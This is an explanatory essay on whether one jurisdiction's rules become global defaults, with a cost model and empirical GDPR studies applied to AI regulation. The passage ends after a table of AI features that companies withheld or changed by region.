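# Do One Jurisdiction's AI Rules Become Global Defaults? The Evidence

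## How a rule made in one place can spread to the rest of the world

A government's laws ordinarily bind the people and companies that live, work or trade in its territory, but some also affect what people get in other countries. A manufacturer that has to redesign a product for one large market may find it cheaper to sell the new design everywhere. Political scientists and lawyers have studied this kind of spread since the 1990s, first for car exhausts, food and chemicals and later for personal data. The European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, extended the idea to AI.

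The scholars who worked out how one jurisdiction's rules spread to others listed conditions for it to happen. AI products meet some of these conditions easily and others only sometimes. People often leave the conditions out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that a global firm facing many regimes complies with the strictest and then lobbies the other jurisdictions to match it.

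### The California effect

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can make rules stricter as well as weaker. He called the tightening the California effect, after the state whose strict car emission rules other places ended up following. His view went against most of the public argument about trade in the 1990s. Critics of globalisation feared a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. Their model was Delaware, which won a competition among American states to offer the registration rules that managers liked best. The states competed because a company may register in any one of them and operate in all of them.

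*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) explains how exporters can help spread a strict rule. Exporters to a rich and strict market must meet its standards. Once they have paid to do so, they want their own government to adopt the same standards, because they could then make one product in larger runs and their rivals at home would have to adjust too. Environmental campaigners also want the stricter rule, for their own reasons, which gives the exporters an ally. Scholars call such pairings "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both had reason to favour bans on selling alcohol. The legal scholar Peter Swire added that once producers meet a strict standard in one place, their competitors elsewhere can hardly argue that nobody could meet it at reasonable cost.

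Canada, for example, tightened its car emission standards step by step as California and the US federal government tightened theirs. George Hoberg and colleagues, who studied this, thought Canada was lucky to have the US as its neighbour, because the pressure would have been quite different if 80% of Canada's exports had gone to Mexico instead of 3%.

The effect sometimes fails. When Europe banned hormone-treated beef, American producers lost an important market, but the United States did not change its rules. Sebastian Princen, who compared several such disputes, attributed this partly to the cost of adjusting, which was large for beef but modest in a dispute over fur, where the Americans did adjust. The essays collected in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* report mixed results overall, with some movement towards stricter standards but considerable remaining differences between countries.

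### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended Vogel's idea worldwide and argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to set global rules on its own across many fields of law. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the same argument, emphasizes market forces. The EU does not need to sign a treaty or threaten anyone. Foreign companies would often prefer a different rule, but they adjust because losing European customers would cost them more.

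Bradford distinguishes a *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies follow the EU rule in places where no law requires it, from a *de jure* one, in which other governments write a similar rule into their own law. She expects the first to make the second more likely, since companies that already comply everywhere have a reason to lobby for the rule at home. Often, though, other governments don't adopt the rule. Her examples are American competition, privacy and food safety law, which stayed different from European law even though much of global business followed European rules.

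The step from companies to governments, through lobbying, is the least documented. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung looked for cases for their study of whether EU AI rules would spread, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They report that this route is common for American and Californian rules, but that researchers have demonstrated it for only one EU rule, a voluntary scheme for environmental management. Governments may also copy an EU rule because they think the text is good and want to save themselves the drafting, because they meet it in international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where the EU promotes its own standards, or because the EU makes trade easier for countries with matching laws. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore use "Brussels effect" for any spread of EU rules beyond the EU, whatever the cause. This wider sense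 has become common and is more practical, because it is much easier to see that a foreign law resembles an EU law than to establish why it was copied. "California effect" then refers to the same spread when it starts from one strict state or country within a larger market.

### Laws written to reach abroad

Some laws explicitly cover foreign companies, and people easily mistake compliance with them for a Brussels effect. In *The global reach of EU law*, Joanne Scott (2019) distinguishes three ways EU law can reach beyond the EU: the EU may apply its law to conduct abroad, it may extend its law based on some link with its territory, or its rules may spread through the Brussels effect.

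The AI Act has much of the first two. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Recital 22, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the Act to providers in other countries when they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a foreign company that sells European employers a tool for assessing job applicants. The company is legally required to follow the Act for these clients. The Act's rules would begin to spread beyond its legal reach if the company gave the same version to an employer in Brazil who assesses only Brazilian applicants.

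European courts have not always extended this legal reach as far as they could. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court considered whether a person's right to have links removed from search results covers every version of a search engine worldwide. According to TLBlog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU*, the judges noted that countries balance privacy and freedom of information differently. They declined to hold that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, always requires worldwide removal, but they left member states free to order it.

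Legal reach and voluntary spread reinforce each other. The more of a company's business a law covers directly, the less likely it is that a second version of its product will be worth keeping for the rest. Siegmann and Anderljung saw the AI Act's proposed scope, which was narrower than the GDPR's, as a factor against its voluntary spread.

### Bradford's five conditions

The first condition is that the jurisdiction's market makes up a large share of the affected companies' sales. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little influence on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it strongly influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many there. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world market at 15% or more in 2022, which is a lot for a developer to give up.

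To make a rule worth obeying, the government must also have the staff, the expertise and the power to punish violations. Bradford calls this *regulatory capacity* and uses it to explain why some very large economies have set few global standards. In AI, the doubt is whether regulators will have enough staff. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expected its proposed AI Act to require between one and 25 extra staff in each member state, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called far too few.

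The rules also have to be strict. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the milder ones too, so the strictest one has the influence. Until the 1980s, the United States had stricter consumer and environmental laws than Europe, but Europe's then became stricter. If two countries are each stricter on different points, a company that sells the same product in both may end up exceeding what either government requires. AI rules already differ in this way. By early 2022, China had rules for recommendation algorithms that in some respects went further than what the EU was planning.

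Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule targets something that cannot easily leave the jurisdiction, which she calls an *inelastic* target. Capital moves more easily than consumers do, so she expected a European tax on financial transactions to send trading elsewhere. With AI, a chatbot user in Madrid will not move abroad to get a missing feature, but a company may be able to run its next training job in a foreign data centre.

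These four conditions only get a company to obey the rule in the strict market. Whether the rule spreads further depends on the fifth, *non-divisibility*, which means that the company cannot sensibly keep different standards in different places. The obstacle may be legal. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after the American authorities had cleared it, and this ended the deal everywhere because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe. Most often it is financial. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals law because separate product lines would have cost more. An AI developer can put a notice on a chatbot in one country alone, but it cannot easily remove a set of books from a finished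 model for one country's users.

Bradford gives examples where this condition fails. Film distributors gave DVDs regional codes so that they could vary prices and release dates. Employers easily pay different minimum wages in different countries. Even in the car industry, where the California effect got its name, companies use different technology to meet different emission standards. She also points out that companies have a reason to invent ways around technical obstacles, and that Google might later be able to separate what it could not in 2014. That caveat is a strong one for software sold over the internet.

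### What the company compares

Siegmann and Anderljung turn the fifth condition into a comparison of costs. A company facing a strict new rule decides whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to sell the strict version everywhere or split, which means offering different versions depending on where the user is. In practice, it makes these two decisions together.

Their full comparison has many terms, but three quantities carry most of it:

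- *C* is the cost of complying in the strict market: the redesign, the paperwork, any sales lost there.
- *D* is the cost of keeping two versions. It includes duplicated engineering, separate documentation and some way of telling which users are where.
- *L* is the profit lost elsewhere by selling the strict version there, either because customers like it less or because each extra user adds to the cost of compliance.

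Before the rule, a company earns a profit of *P* in the strict market and *W* everywhere else. If it leaves the strict market, it earns *W*. If it stays and sells a separate version there, it earns *P* − *C* + *W* − *D*. If it sells the strict version everywhere, it earns *P* − *C* + *W* − *L*. So a company that stays will sell the strict version everywhere when *D* is greater than *L*, and it will stay only if *P* is greater than *C* plus the smaller of *D* and *L*.

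An invented example shows how the answer reverses. Suppose the company earns 100 in the strict market and 300 elsewhere, and *L* stays at 30.

| Invented costs | Keep two versions | Strict version everywhere | Leave the strict market | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 20, *D* = 5 | 375 | 350 | 300 | split |
| *C* = 20, *D* = 60 | 320 | 350 | 300 | extend |
| *C* = 75, *D* = 60 | 265 | 295 | 300 | leave |
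| *C* = 75, *D* = 5 | 320 | 295 | 300 | split |

The first two rows have the same law, market and customers. They differ only in the cost of running two versions, which changes how far the law reaches.

*C* appears in both of the options that keep the company in the market, so it cancels when the company chooses between them. A burdensome rule is therefore no more likely to spread than a light one, unless it also changes *D* or *L*. A high *C* does drive companies out of the market. In the last two rows, cheap splitting keeps a company in a strict market that it would otherwise leave. The engineering that stops a rule from spreading may therefore also keep the product on sale where the rule applies.

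Market size affects *L*. Suppose *L* is a tenth of the profit the company earns outside the EU, and *D* stays at 60. The company then uses the strict version everywhere as long as it earns less than 600 outside the EU, and offers separate versions once it earns more. Growth in markets outside the EU therefore weakens the company's incentive to use the strict version worldwide, even if nothing in the EU changes.

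*L* also depends on what the rule requires. If it requires one thorough risk assessment, the company can reuse the result worldwide at almost no extra cost, so *L* is close to zero. If it requires human attention for every user, *L* grows with the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation. One 2021 estimate put the number of Facebook moderators between 15,000 and 35,000, and that number has to grow roughly in line with the number of users. *L* can also be negative. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark, the label for products that meet European safety rules, as a sign of quality, so a company with such customers would extend the strict version even if splitting were free.

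Part of *D* is the cost of sorting users by location, which online services usually do by checking an internet address or the country of an app store account. Switching a feature or protection on or off by location is called *geofencing*. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to be cheap if regulators accept a good-faith effort, and more expensive if a company faces heavy fines each time it gets a user's location wrong. A company that already keeps separate products, as many do for China, has paid part of *D* before a new rule is made. That is one reason they thought Chinese rules were unlikely to spread through companies' choices.

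The arithmetic assumes that the strict version is legal everywhere, which stops being true once two governments make incompatible demands. It also leaves out how companies respond to one another. In a market with few sellers, companies watch their rivals, and if all of them adopt the strict version, none loses customers to a laxer one. The large platforms' decision to apply the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide may be an example. The arithmetic leaves out reputation too. Nestlé has drawn criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and an AI company that protects only its European users could expect the same, including from its own staff. I doubt reputation matters much when the profit at stake is large, but it could be decisive when the protections cost little.

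### The fork point

How large *D* is for an AI product depends on its *fork point*, the stage at which the two versions have to diverge.

A developer first gathers data, mostly text, images and code. It then trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the data well. Next, it fine-tunes the model with a much shorter round of training on chosen examples, which shapes how the model answers. Finally, it offers the model through an app or a connection for other companies' software, with filters, notices and settings around it. This order is approximate, because developers repeat steps and update models after release.

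When two versions diverge at some stage, the developer shares the work before it and pays twice for everything from that stage on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that data costs 10, training 80, fine-tuning 8 and the interface 2. A rule that requires different data means redoing every stage, so *D* is 100. If the data can stay but the training must differ, *D* is 90. It falls to 10 if the versions diverge at fine-tuning and 2 if they diverge at the interface. With *L* at 30, as in the earlier example, the company is better off with a single strict version worldwide in the first two cases and with separate versions in the last two.

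An early fork is expensive because the company has to train more than one model. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and note that the computation used to train leading models had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. An early fork also divides the user data that companies rely on to improve a product, while a late fork avoids both the extra training and the split in data.

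Tesla's Autopilot is an example of a late fork. When new rules on driver assistance came into force in Europe, Tesla cut back Autopilot's functions there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine also allows a late fork, because a line of text in the interface satisfies it. Requirements that training data be representative, or that a model stay reliable in unfamiliar situations, may require a much earlier fork, because a developer might have to collect new data or retrain the model to meet them.

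If a developer can satisfy a rule about bias by fine-tuning the finished model or filtering its answers, it can create a separate version for that jurisdiction late in development, at little cost. How late it can do this depends on the regulator's wording and the engineers' ingenuity, and over time the engineers will look for the latest point the wording allows.

An early fork does not guarantee that a rule will spread, either. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act would have required the data for high-risk systems to take account of the place where people would use them. Under a very strict reading, this could have meant training on European data alone. Few customers outside Europe would want such a model, so *L* would be high along with *D*, and companies might well have kept two versions or left the European market. Laws that require companies to store or process citizens' data inside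 the country have a similar effect, because they force part of the split that companies would otherwise try to avoid.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. After publication, the developer no longer controls the interface, so it cannot turn off a feature for users in one country. Anything it built into the parameters to satisfy one government reaches users everywhere, although people who download the model can often remove it with further training.

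### Product rules and production rules

The rules discussed so far are *product rules*, which govern what companies may sell or offer in a territory. *Production rules* govern how companies may make something, or whether they may make it at all. Nearly everyone who has written on the California effect agrees that it works much better for product rules.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf used steel to explain why rules about how a product is made may not spread. A buyer cannot tell whether steel came from a dirty furnace or one with the most expensive emission controls, or whether the workers who built a car had sick pay. If a country sets strict rules for its own furnaces, foreign steelmakers have no reason to change theirs, because they can still sell there. Swire concluded that, in nature conservation, no California effect stops other countries from killing dolphins and cutting down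 rainforests.

Jonathan Golub found that greener EU members such as Germany and Denmark could keep non-compliant goods out of their markets, and that the EU often settled the resulting disputes by raising the common product standard to near their level. These countries had no similar way to influence how other members ran their factories. Common standards in that area, including those for sulphur dioxide and waste disposal, tended to end up near what most members were already doing.

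Vogel and Kagan allow that a multinational that already runs clean factories in a strict country may gain from strict factory rules elsewhere, and may join campaigners in asking for them. They call it an open question how often this outweighs companies' usual preference for weaker rules.

Governments can also link the two kinds of rule by making the right to sell a product depend on how it was made. In the fur dispute that Princen studied, the European Community set conditions on how trappers caught the animals, and used access to its market to press for changes in Canada and, to a lesser degree, in the United States. Similarly, under Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained.

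Whether the AI Act can extend EU copyright rules to models trained abroad is disputed. Copyright normally follows the law of the country where the copying happens. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, asks what should happen to a model trained abroad in compliance with local law when that law differs from Europe's. Some lawyers read the Act's passage on this as a condition of entry to the market. A sceptical post on Wolters Kluwer's blog, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, argues that the condition is not binding because it appears in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. Even a binding condition would reach only developers who want to sell in that market, and it could cost them no more than the market is worth to them.

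A rule with no such bridge works differently. One example is a *national halt*, an order by one country to stop developing *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) above a set limit. Laws often identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. If the order applies only within that country, a developer elsewhere has no strict version to extend and no market to lose, so it has no reason to compare *D* with *L*. A developer inside the country can stop or try to move. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that if the AI Act had covered research directly, some of that research would probably have left Europe.

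Many studies have found that pollution rules hardly affect where companies build factories, which suggests that regulation may not drive many companies away. The usual explanation, though, is that these rules cost most companies little, whereas an order to stop would cost them a lot.

### When a rule has really spread

A rule has spread through companies' choices only if it leads companies to do something abroad that they would not otherwise have done. This is hard to test because it requires knowing what companies would have done if nobody had passed the rule.

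Similar conduct in two places is weak evidence by itself that a rule spread from one to the other. Colin Bennett, who studied why countries' policies grow alike, found several causes besides economic pressure. Officials copy one another, experts in different capitals belong to the same networks, and international agreements make laws more alike. Governments also often face the same problem at the same time and choose the same solution. Siegmann and Anderljung faced this difficulty with duties to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, because California already had a law on the subject and may have had more influence than the EU. Older cases are uncertain for the same reason. Many countries adopted privacy laws that resemble the EU's 1995 directive, but some scholars trace them to an earlier convention of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. That convention had also influenced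 the directive.

Documents can also mislead. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language model providers still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, while the AI Act had left only faint traces. Only the French company Mistral referred to the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. The first finding fits a Brussels effect, but a company can easily adopt the GDPR's wording without letting users outside Europe do anything they could not do before. The second finding is weaker evidence against such an effect than it looks, because a developer could change how it tests or documents its models in response to the AI Act without mentioning this in a privacy policy.

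Better evidence would show that a company changed what it did outside the strict market around the date the rule took effect, while similar companies with no customers in that market carried on as before. The evidence is stronger still if the company could have cheaply kept its old version for everyone else but dropped it anyway. Researchers can seldom get all of this, and they almost always miss cases where a company abandons a planned product worldwide because of one government's rule, since these leave nothing to count.

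## The EU's privacy law and what websites did outside Europe

Much of the measured evidence on whether EU digital rules spread comes from the GDPR. The law took effect on 25 May 2018, and anyone can load a website and record what it does. Researchers could therefore compare websites before and after that date, and compare sites the law covered with sites it did not.

The GDPR covers nearly all handling of personal data by companies and public bodies. A company needs a legal ground to handle the data, which for websites is usually the visitor's consent or the company's own "legitimate interests". Consent counts only if the company has clearly described each intended use, and people can withdraw it at any time. They can also ask to see or correct their data, have it deleted once the company no longer needs it, or take a copy to a competitor. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,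 whichever is higher. Under the previous rules, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a site stores anything inessential on a visitor's device, which is why European visitors see so many cookie banners.

The GDPR binds companies established in the EU even when their users are elsewhere. It also binds foreign companies when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It generally does not apply when both the company and its users are outside the EU, so a *de facto* Brussels effect would have to show up in how foreign companies treat those users.

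### The first months

Most web pages make the visitor's browser contact other companies' servers, for example to fetch adverts, count visitors or play videos. Each contact can reveal something about the visitor. Some of these companies place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted these contacts on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The average page contacted 15.6 outside domains, and 6.7 of them set cookies.

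The researchers sorted the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site served Europeans. They estimated how far the numbers dropped when the law took effect, after allowing for the existing trend.

| Owner based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | non-EU | yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
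| outside the EU | EU | yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| outside the EU | non-EU | no | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Peukert and colleagues present the last row as the first large-scale evidence of a Brussels effect in privacy. But the effect was small, because 2.2% of the roughly 15 outside contacts on a page is a third of one contact. It was also brief, and by mid-November 2018 these sites contacted more outside domains than just before the law. Their cookie use was back to its old level by October, while sites bound by the law kept theirs lower. Cookies then fell in all four groups, around the time that Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked many of them.

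The cost of running two versions can't explain the last row, because a site with no European audience doesn't need a European version. Peukert and colleagues suggest that some owners hoped to enter the EU market later or expected a similar law at home. Others may have been unsure whether the law covered them, since in 2018 it was unclear how regulators would decide whether a foreign site was targeting Europeans.

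The third row is better evidence on the cost argument. These pages were loaded on computers in California, so the 4.5% drop is what an American visitor would have seen on foreign sites that also served Europeans. The law protected only the European visitors, but the sites evidently removed some outside services for everyone. A browser add-on that recorded pages as real users loaded them also showed a decline in both regions.

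Most of the reduction came from less popular sites, and the 599 sites in the sample that ranked among the world's thousand most visited contributed little. This fits poorly with a theory that is mainly about large multinationals. The study also lacks a clean control group, because any website might have reacted to the law. Peukert and colleagues partly addressed this by checking piracy sites, whose owners had little reason to care about the GDPR, and found no significant change.

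Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022), in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers*, followed 909 news and media sites in the United States and six European countries for a year longer, until November 2019. They visited each from both European and American internet addresses. Tracking fell at first on both American and European sites, then rose again on the European ones several months later.

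Sites with many European readers either changed little, in some cases by claiming a legitimate interest in the data, or apparently paused their data collection and then rebuilt it. The sites that cut data collection the most and for the longest had few European readers and so little advertising income to lose. Some foreign sites blocked European visitors altogether. Lefrere and colleagues also confirmed that American news sites treated American and European visitors differently.

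News sites depend heavily on advertising, so they had more reason than most sites to resume tracking. Some of the measurements also began only in April 2018, too late to detect changes at sites that had prepared early. In the published version, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026) put more weight on how publishers adapted. They report that European publishers collected less data and used consent tools, and kept producing content and attracting readers about as well as American ones.

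### What companies promised in writing

Outsiders can see which servers a page contacts but not what a company does with the data afterwards. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, therefore studied privacy policies, which companies in both the EU and the United States risk penalties for breaking. The sample covered 693 websites, with weekly copies where available from November 2017 to October 2019. It included 357 popular sites run from outside the EU, in the version shown to Americans, and 336 sites for German or British users.

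The average length of the American versions grew by about 17% between April and July 2018, mostly within a few weeks of the GDPR taking effect. The European policies grew by about 60% in the same period. More than a third of the American versions gained no new text.

A longer policy doesn't necessarily give anyone more rights, so Frankenreiter also checked 246 policies by hand against nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data deleted. For the 150 US sites, Frankenreiter checked the promises to Europeans and Americans separately. In October 2018, these sites met an average of 3.0 of the nine requirements for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans. Fifty-two sites met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, while ten did so for Americans.

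According to the article's abstract, most US services gave Europeans more protection than Americans. In the hand-checked sample, 58 of the 150 did. Most of the others met half or less of the list for everybody. The abstract's claim is accurate for the sites that improved their treatment of Europeans, since most of those withheld at least some of the improvement from Americans.

Amazon rewrote the privacy policy on its European sites three days before the law took effect and left its American policy unchanged. WhatsApp did much the same. Pinterest published one policy for everyone but reserved a list of rights for users in the European Economic Area. Airbnb at first told all its users that they could have their data erased, but in January 2019 it changed the policy to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

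Frankenreiter then tested whether the cost of treating Europeans and other users differently explained why some sites gave everyone the new rights. If it did, sites with a large share of European visitors should have been more likely to do so, and so should small sites, which have fewer users over whom to spread the fixed cost of a second system. Among the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies, the share of Europeans made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. The estimated probability of doing so was about 24% for a shopping site with 22 million monthly visits, about 40% for a shopping site with 113 million, and about 81% for a dating site with 22 million.

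Dating sites can tell Europeans from Americans at least as well as other sites can, but their customers have more reason to care about privacy. Frankenreiter concludes that customer demand probably mattered more than the cost of treating the two groups differently, and that the largest companies may also have wanted to head off regulation at home. Frankenreiter's summary for ProMarket calls Google and Facebook, the usual examples of a privacy Brussels effect, "outliers, not the norm". Facebook announced its new worldwide policy during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, when it had an obvious reason to reassure the American public. Seventy sites is a small sample for this kind of test, and popularity may reflect other things, such as a bigger legal department.

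Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that the GDPR's influence spread considerably more beyond Europe. They hand-coded the privacy policies that 177 firms showed to American and European users, before and after the GDPR, and 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. Their results fit the idea that firms want to avoid the cost of meeting different standards in different parts of the company, but do not support another common explanation, that firms fear punishment for mistakenly applying their American policy to a European.

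The strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler suggests that in-house lawyers talk to one another, and that the American part of a company takes the GDPR more seriously when European colleagues do. A simpler explanation may be that some of these firms were doing what their lawyers thought the law required. An EU office can bring a company's data handling under the GDPR even for users elsewhere, and the exact limits of this rule were unsettled. Firms were also more likely to offer Americans the protections that cost little to provide.

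The 75% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a shared policy can still give people different rights, as Pinterest's did. Davis says in the same interview that many American policies fell short of the GDPR and that compliance was imperfect in Europe too.

### Tracking in 2025

For *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck loaded 525 of the world's most popular sites from rented servers in ten countries in January 2025. They stayed on each page for a minute and counted connections to known advertising, analytics and social media trackers. For most comparisons they used the 420 sites that loaded properly in all ten countries.

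These sites connected to an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 when visited from the eight countries outside the EU. The lowest figure was 4.2, in Germany, and the highest was 11.7, in California. Since the same sites were visited from every location, their owners, or the companies that supplied their consent tools, must have been adjusting the pages to the visitor's location.

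The software that loaded the pages did not click on any cookie banners. In Europe, a visitor who ignores the banner has refused consent, but in California a site may track people until they object. When Yu and colleagues tested 36 sites by hand, ignoring the banner instead of accepting it cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany and by 21.1% in California.

Outside the EU, banners were more common than the privacy protection behind them. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 97 showed none anywhere. Yu and colleagues call the 28% a moderate Brussels effect, but they describe the main effect of EU law as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and does little for anyone else.

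Even the 28% may overstate the EU law's effect. Yu and colleagues counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, and the other countries' laws generally require some notice too, so part of the spread may be a response to those laws. In California, a banner can also appear on a page that has already begun tracking. Still, sites with banners connected to fewer trackers on average (7.6) than sites without them (9.6).

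The study compares countries in a single month and has no earlier measurement of the same sites, so it can't rule out that visitors outside Europe would have met even more trackers if the EU had never passed the law. The 50.5% shows how differently the sites treated visitors inside and outside Europe, but some of the law's effect could still have spread.

It has also become easy for websites to treat visitors differently by country, because site owners can buy a service that sorts visitors by location instead of building their own. In 23.6% of the visits, the page contacted a location service run by OneTrust, a company that supplies consent banners.

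### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A company can easily limit the right to deletion to Europeans, because people have to request deletion and the company can then check where they live. Outside services are built into a web page, so in 2018 it was probably simpler to remove one for everybody than for Europeans alone. Frankenreiter acknowledges that privacy policies would not show this kind of change. American visitors could therefore have been tracked slightly less in the summer of 2018 without gaining any new rights.

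The studies also covered different companies. Most of Peukert and colleagues' sites were small, and most had no measurable European audience. Frankenreiter picked sites that were popular in the United States, including some with hardly any European users and no reason to react. Those sites explain only a little of the gap, because the American policies of services known to serve Europeans still grew by only 19%. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis compared American and European policies within the same firms. The closest match in Frankenreiter's data is 67 services with separate American and European policies, 33 of which added clearly more new text to the European one. Some of the other 34 may have changed neither policy, but for these firms the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest.

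Timing probably matters too. In May 2018 companies faced much larger fines and had little idea how regulators would calculate them, so cutting back everywhere was a quick way to limit the risk. Later they could see what regulators punished, and they could buy tools that applied the strict settings only where needed. This would explain why Peukert and colleagues saw a worldwide drop that soon faded and why Yu and colleagues found large differences by location in 2025. The explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies followed the same sites from 2018 to 2025.

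### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

Microsoft and Facebook both made worldwide promises when the GDPR arrived. In May 2018, a few days before the law took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to all its consumer customers. People anywhere could ask to see the data it held on them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. The extra cost was probably modest, because Microsoft had to build the tools for Europeans anyway and most people never use such rights. Microsoft also depended much less on advertising than Facebook did. Its promise covered rights that people have to exercise themselves, which is different from a European-style ban on tracking without consent.

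Facebook had announced in April that it was offering new privacy protections to everyone, wherever they lived. Before the law took effect, it also changed which of its companies served users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East, replacing its European subsidiary with an American company.

The European subsidiary would have owed these people GDPR rights by law, because it was established in the EU. After Facebook moved them, they generally had only the protections the company chose to promise. Frankenreiter cites commentators who think Facebook moved these users mainly to avoid enforcement over them.

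Facebook also failed to keep at least one part of its worldwide promise. It had said it would use facial recognition only if users turned the feature on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but for many Americans it was on automatically. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can punish companies for breaking their own privacy policies, included this in the complaint that led to a $5 billion settlement in 2019.

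Facebook is evidence for both sides of the argument. People cite it as an example of the Brussels effect because it published nearly the same policy for everyone, but it also removed a large group of users from the reach of the law behind that policy. Microsoft's customers outside Europe generally can't call on European regulators either. Both companies can withdraw the extra rights later, as Airbnb did, if they become expensive.

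### Privacy laws abroad

Other governments have borrowed from the GDPR too. Brazil modelled its general data protection law closely on it. Brazil, India and South Korea require consent before a site tracks people, as the EU does. California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gives people the right to see, move and delete their data, but lets companies track them until they object. By spring 2024, thirteen American states had comprehensive privacy laws with elements of the GDPR.

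It is less certain how much of this is a *de jure* Brussels effect. Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran argued in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that the GDPR had influenced companies in the United States but had mostly not led the federal government or the states to follow it. States that passed laws later could also copy California's act.

The EU influences countries outside the United States more directly. Companies can send personal data from the EU to another country more easily once the EU has formally judged its data protection adequate, which gives governments a reason to bring their laws closer to Europe's. Some scholars see this as pressure, but Schwartz (2019) describes the adequacy negotiations as collaborative.

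A similar law doesn't guarantee similar treatment. Yu and colleagues compared how actively the ten countries enforced their rules. By March 2026, EU regulators had fined companies 833 times, for a total of about €3 billion, for handling data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil had mostly punished other failings, such as poor responses to data breaches, and many of its early cases concerned public bodies. India had not begun to enforce its 2023 act. Singapore and South Africa had done little to enforce their consent rules, though their privacy laws were more than a decade old.

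Yu and colleagues conclude that privacy laws do little against tracking unless regulators enforce them, and their figures mostly fit this. On the popular global sites, visitors from Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea encountered about nine trackers per site on average, nearly twice as many as visitors from the EU. But visitors from Australia and California encountered more than 11, even though regulators there were more active than those in Brazil or India. Both places allow tracking by default, so the terms of the law also matter.

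The effect of enforcement is hard to isolate in this comparison because the only countries with strong enforcement, Germany and Spain, also had the ePrivacy Directive and belonged to a very large market. South Korea enforced its law more actively than Brazil did, yet both were in the middle group. Among sites with South Korean addresses, 76% connected to at least one tracker and fewer than 2% showed a banner, even though South Korea's consent rule was much like the EU's.

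Brazil is the closest thing to a test, because its law is similar to the GDPR. Fewer than half of the global sites showed a banner to visitors there, compared with almost three-quarters in Germany. Ten sites showed one in Brazil, Germany and Spain but in none of the other seven countries, so a few owners may already have been taking the Brazilian law into account.

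## AI features withheld from or changed for one region

After the GDPR took effect, many websites began treating European visitors differently. AI companies can do the same, or withhold a feature from a region. In each of the four decisions below, the company separated the versions after training the model, so running two cost it little.

| Product | Rule behind the change | Change for everyone | Change in some places only | Fork point |
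|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | EU Digital Markets Act | none | no Siri AI on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU | checks on device and account |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, from 2024 | no order; Meta blamed unpredictable EU regulation | none | no licence for developers based in the EU | licence terms |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2023 | GDPR, enforced by Italy | a switch to keep chats out of training | an objection form in Europe, age checks in Italy | interface and data handling |
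| Grok on X, 2026 | several countries' laws on intimate images and online safety | no editing of real people into revealing clothes through Grok's X account | no new images of this kind where they are illegal | filters around the model |

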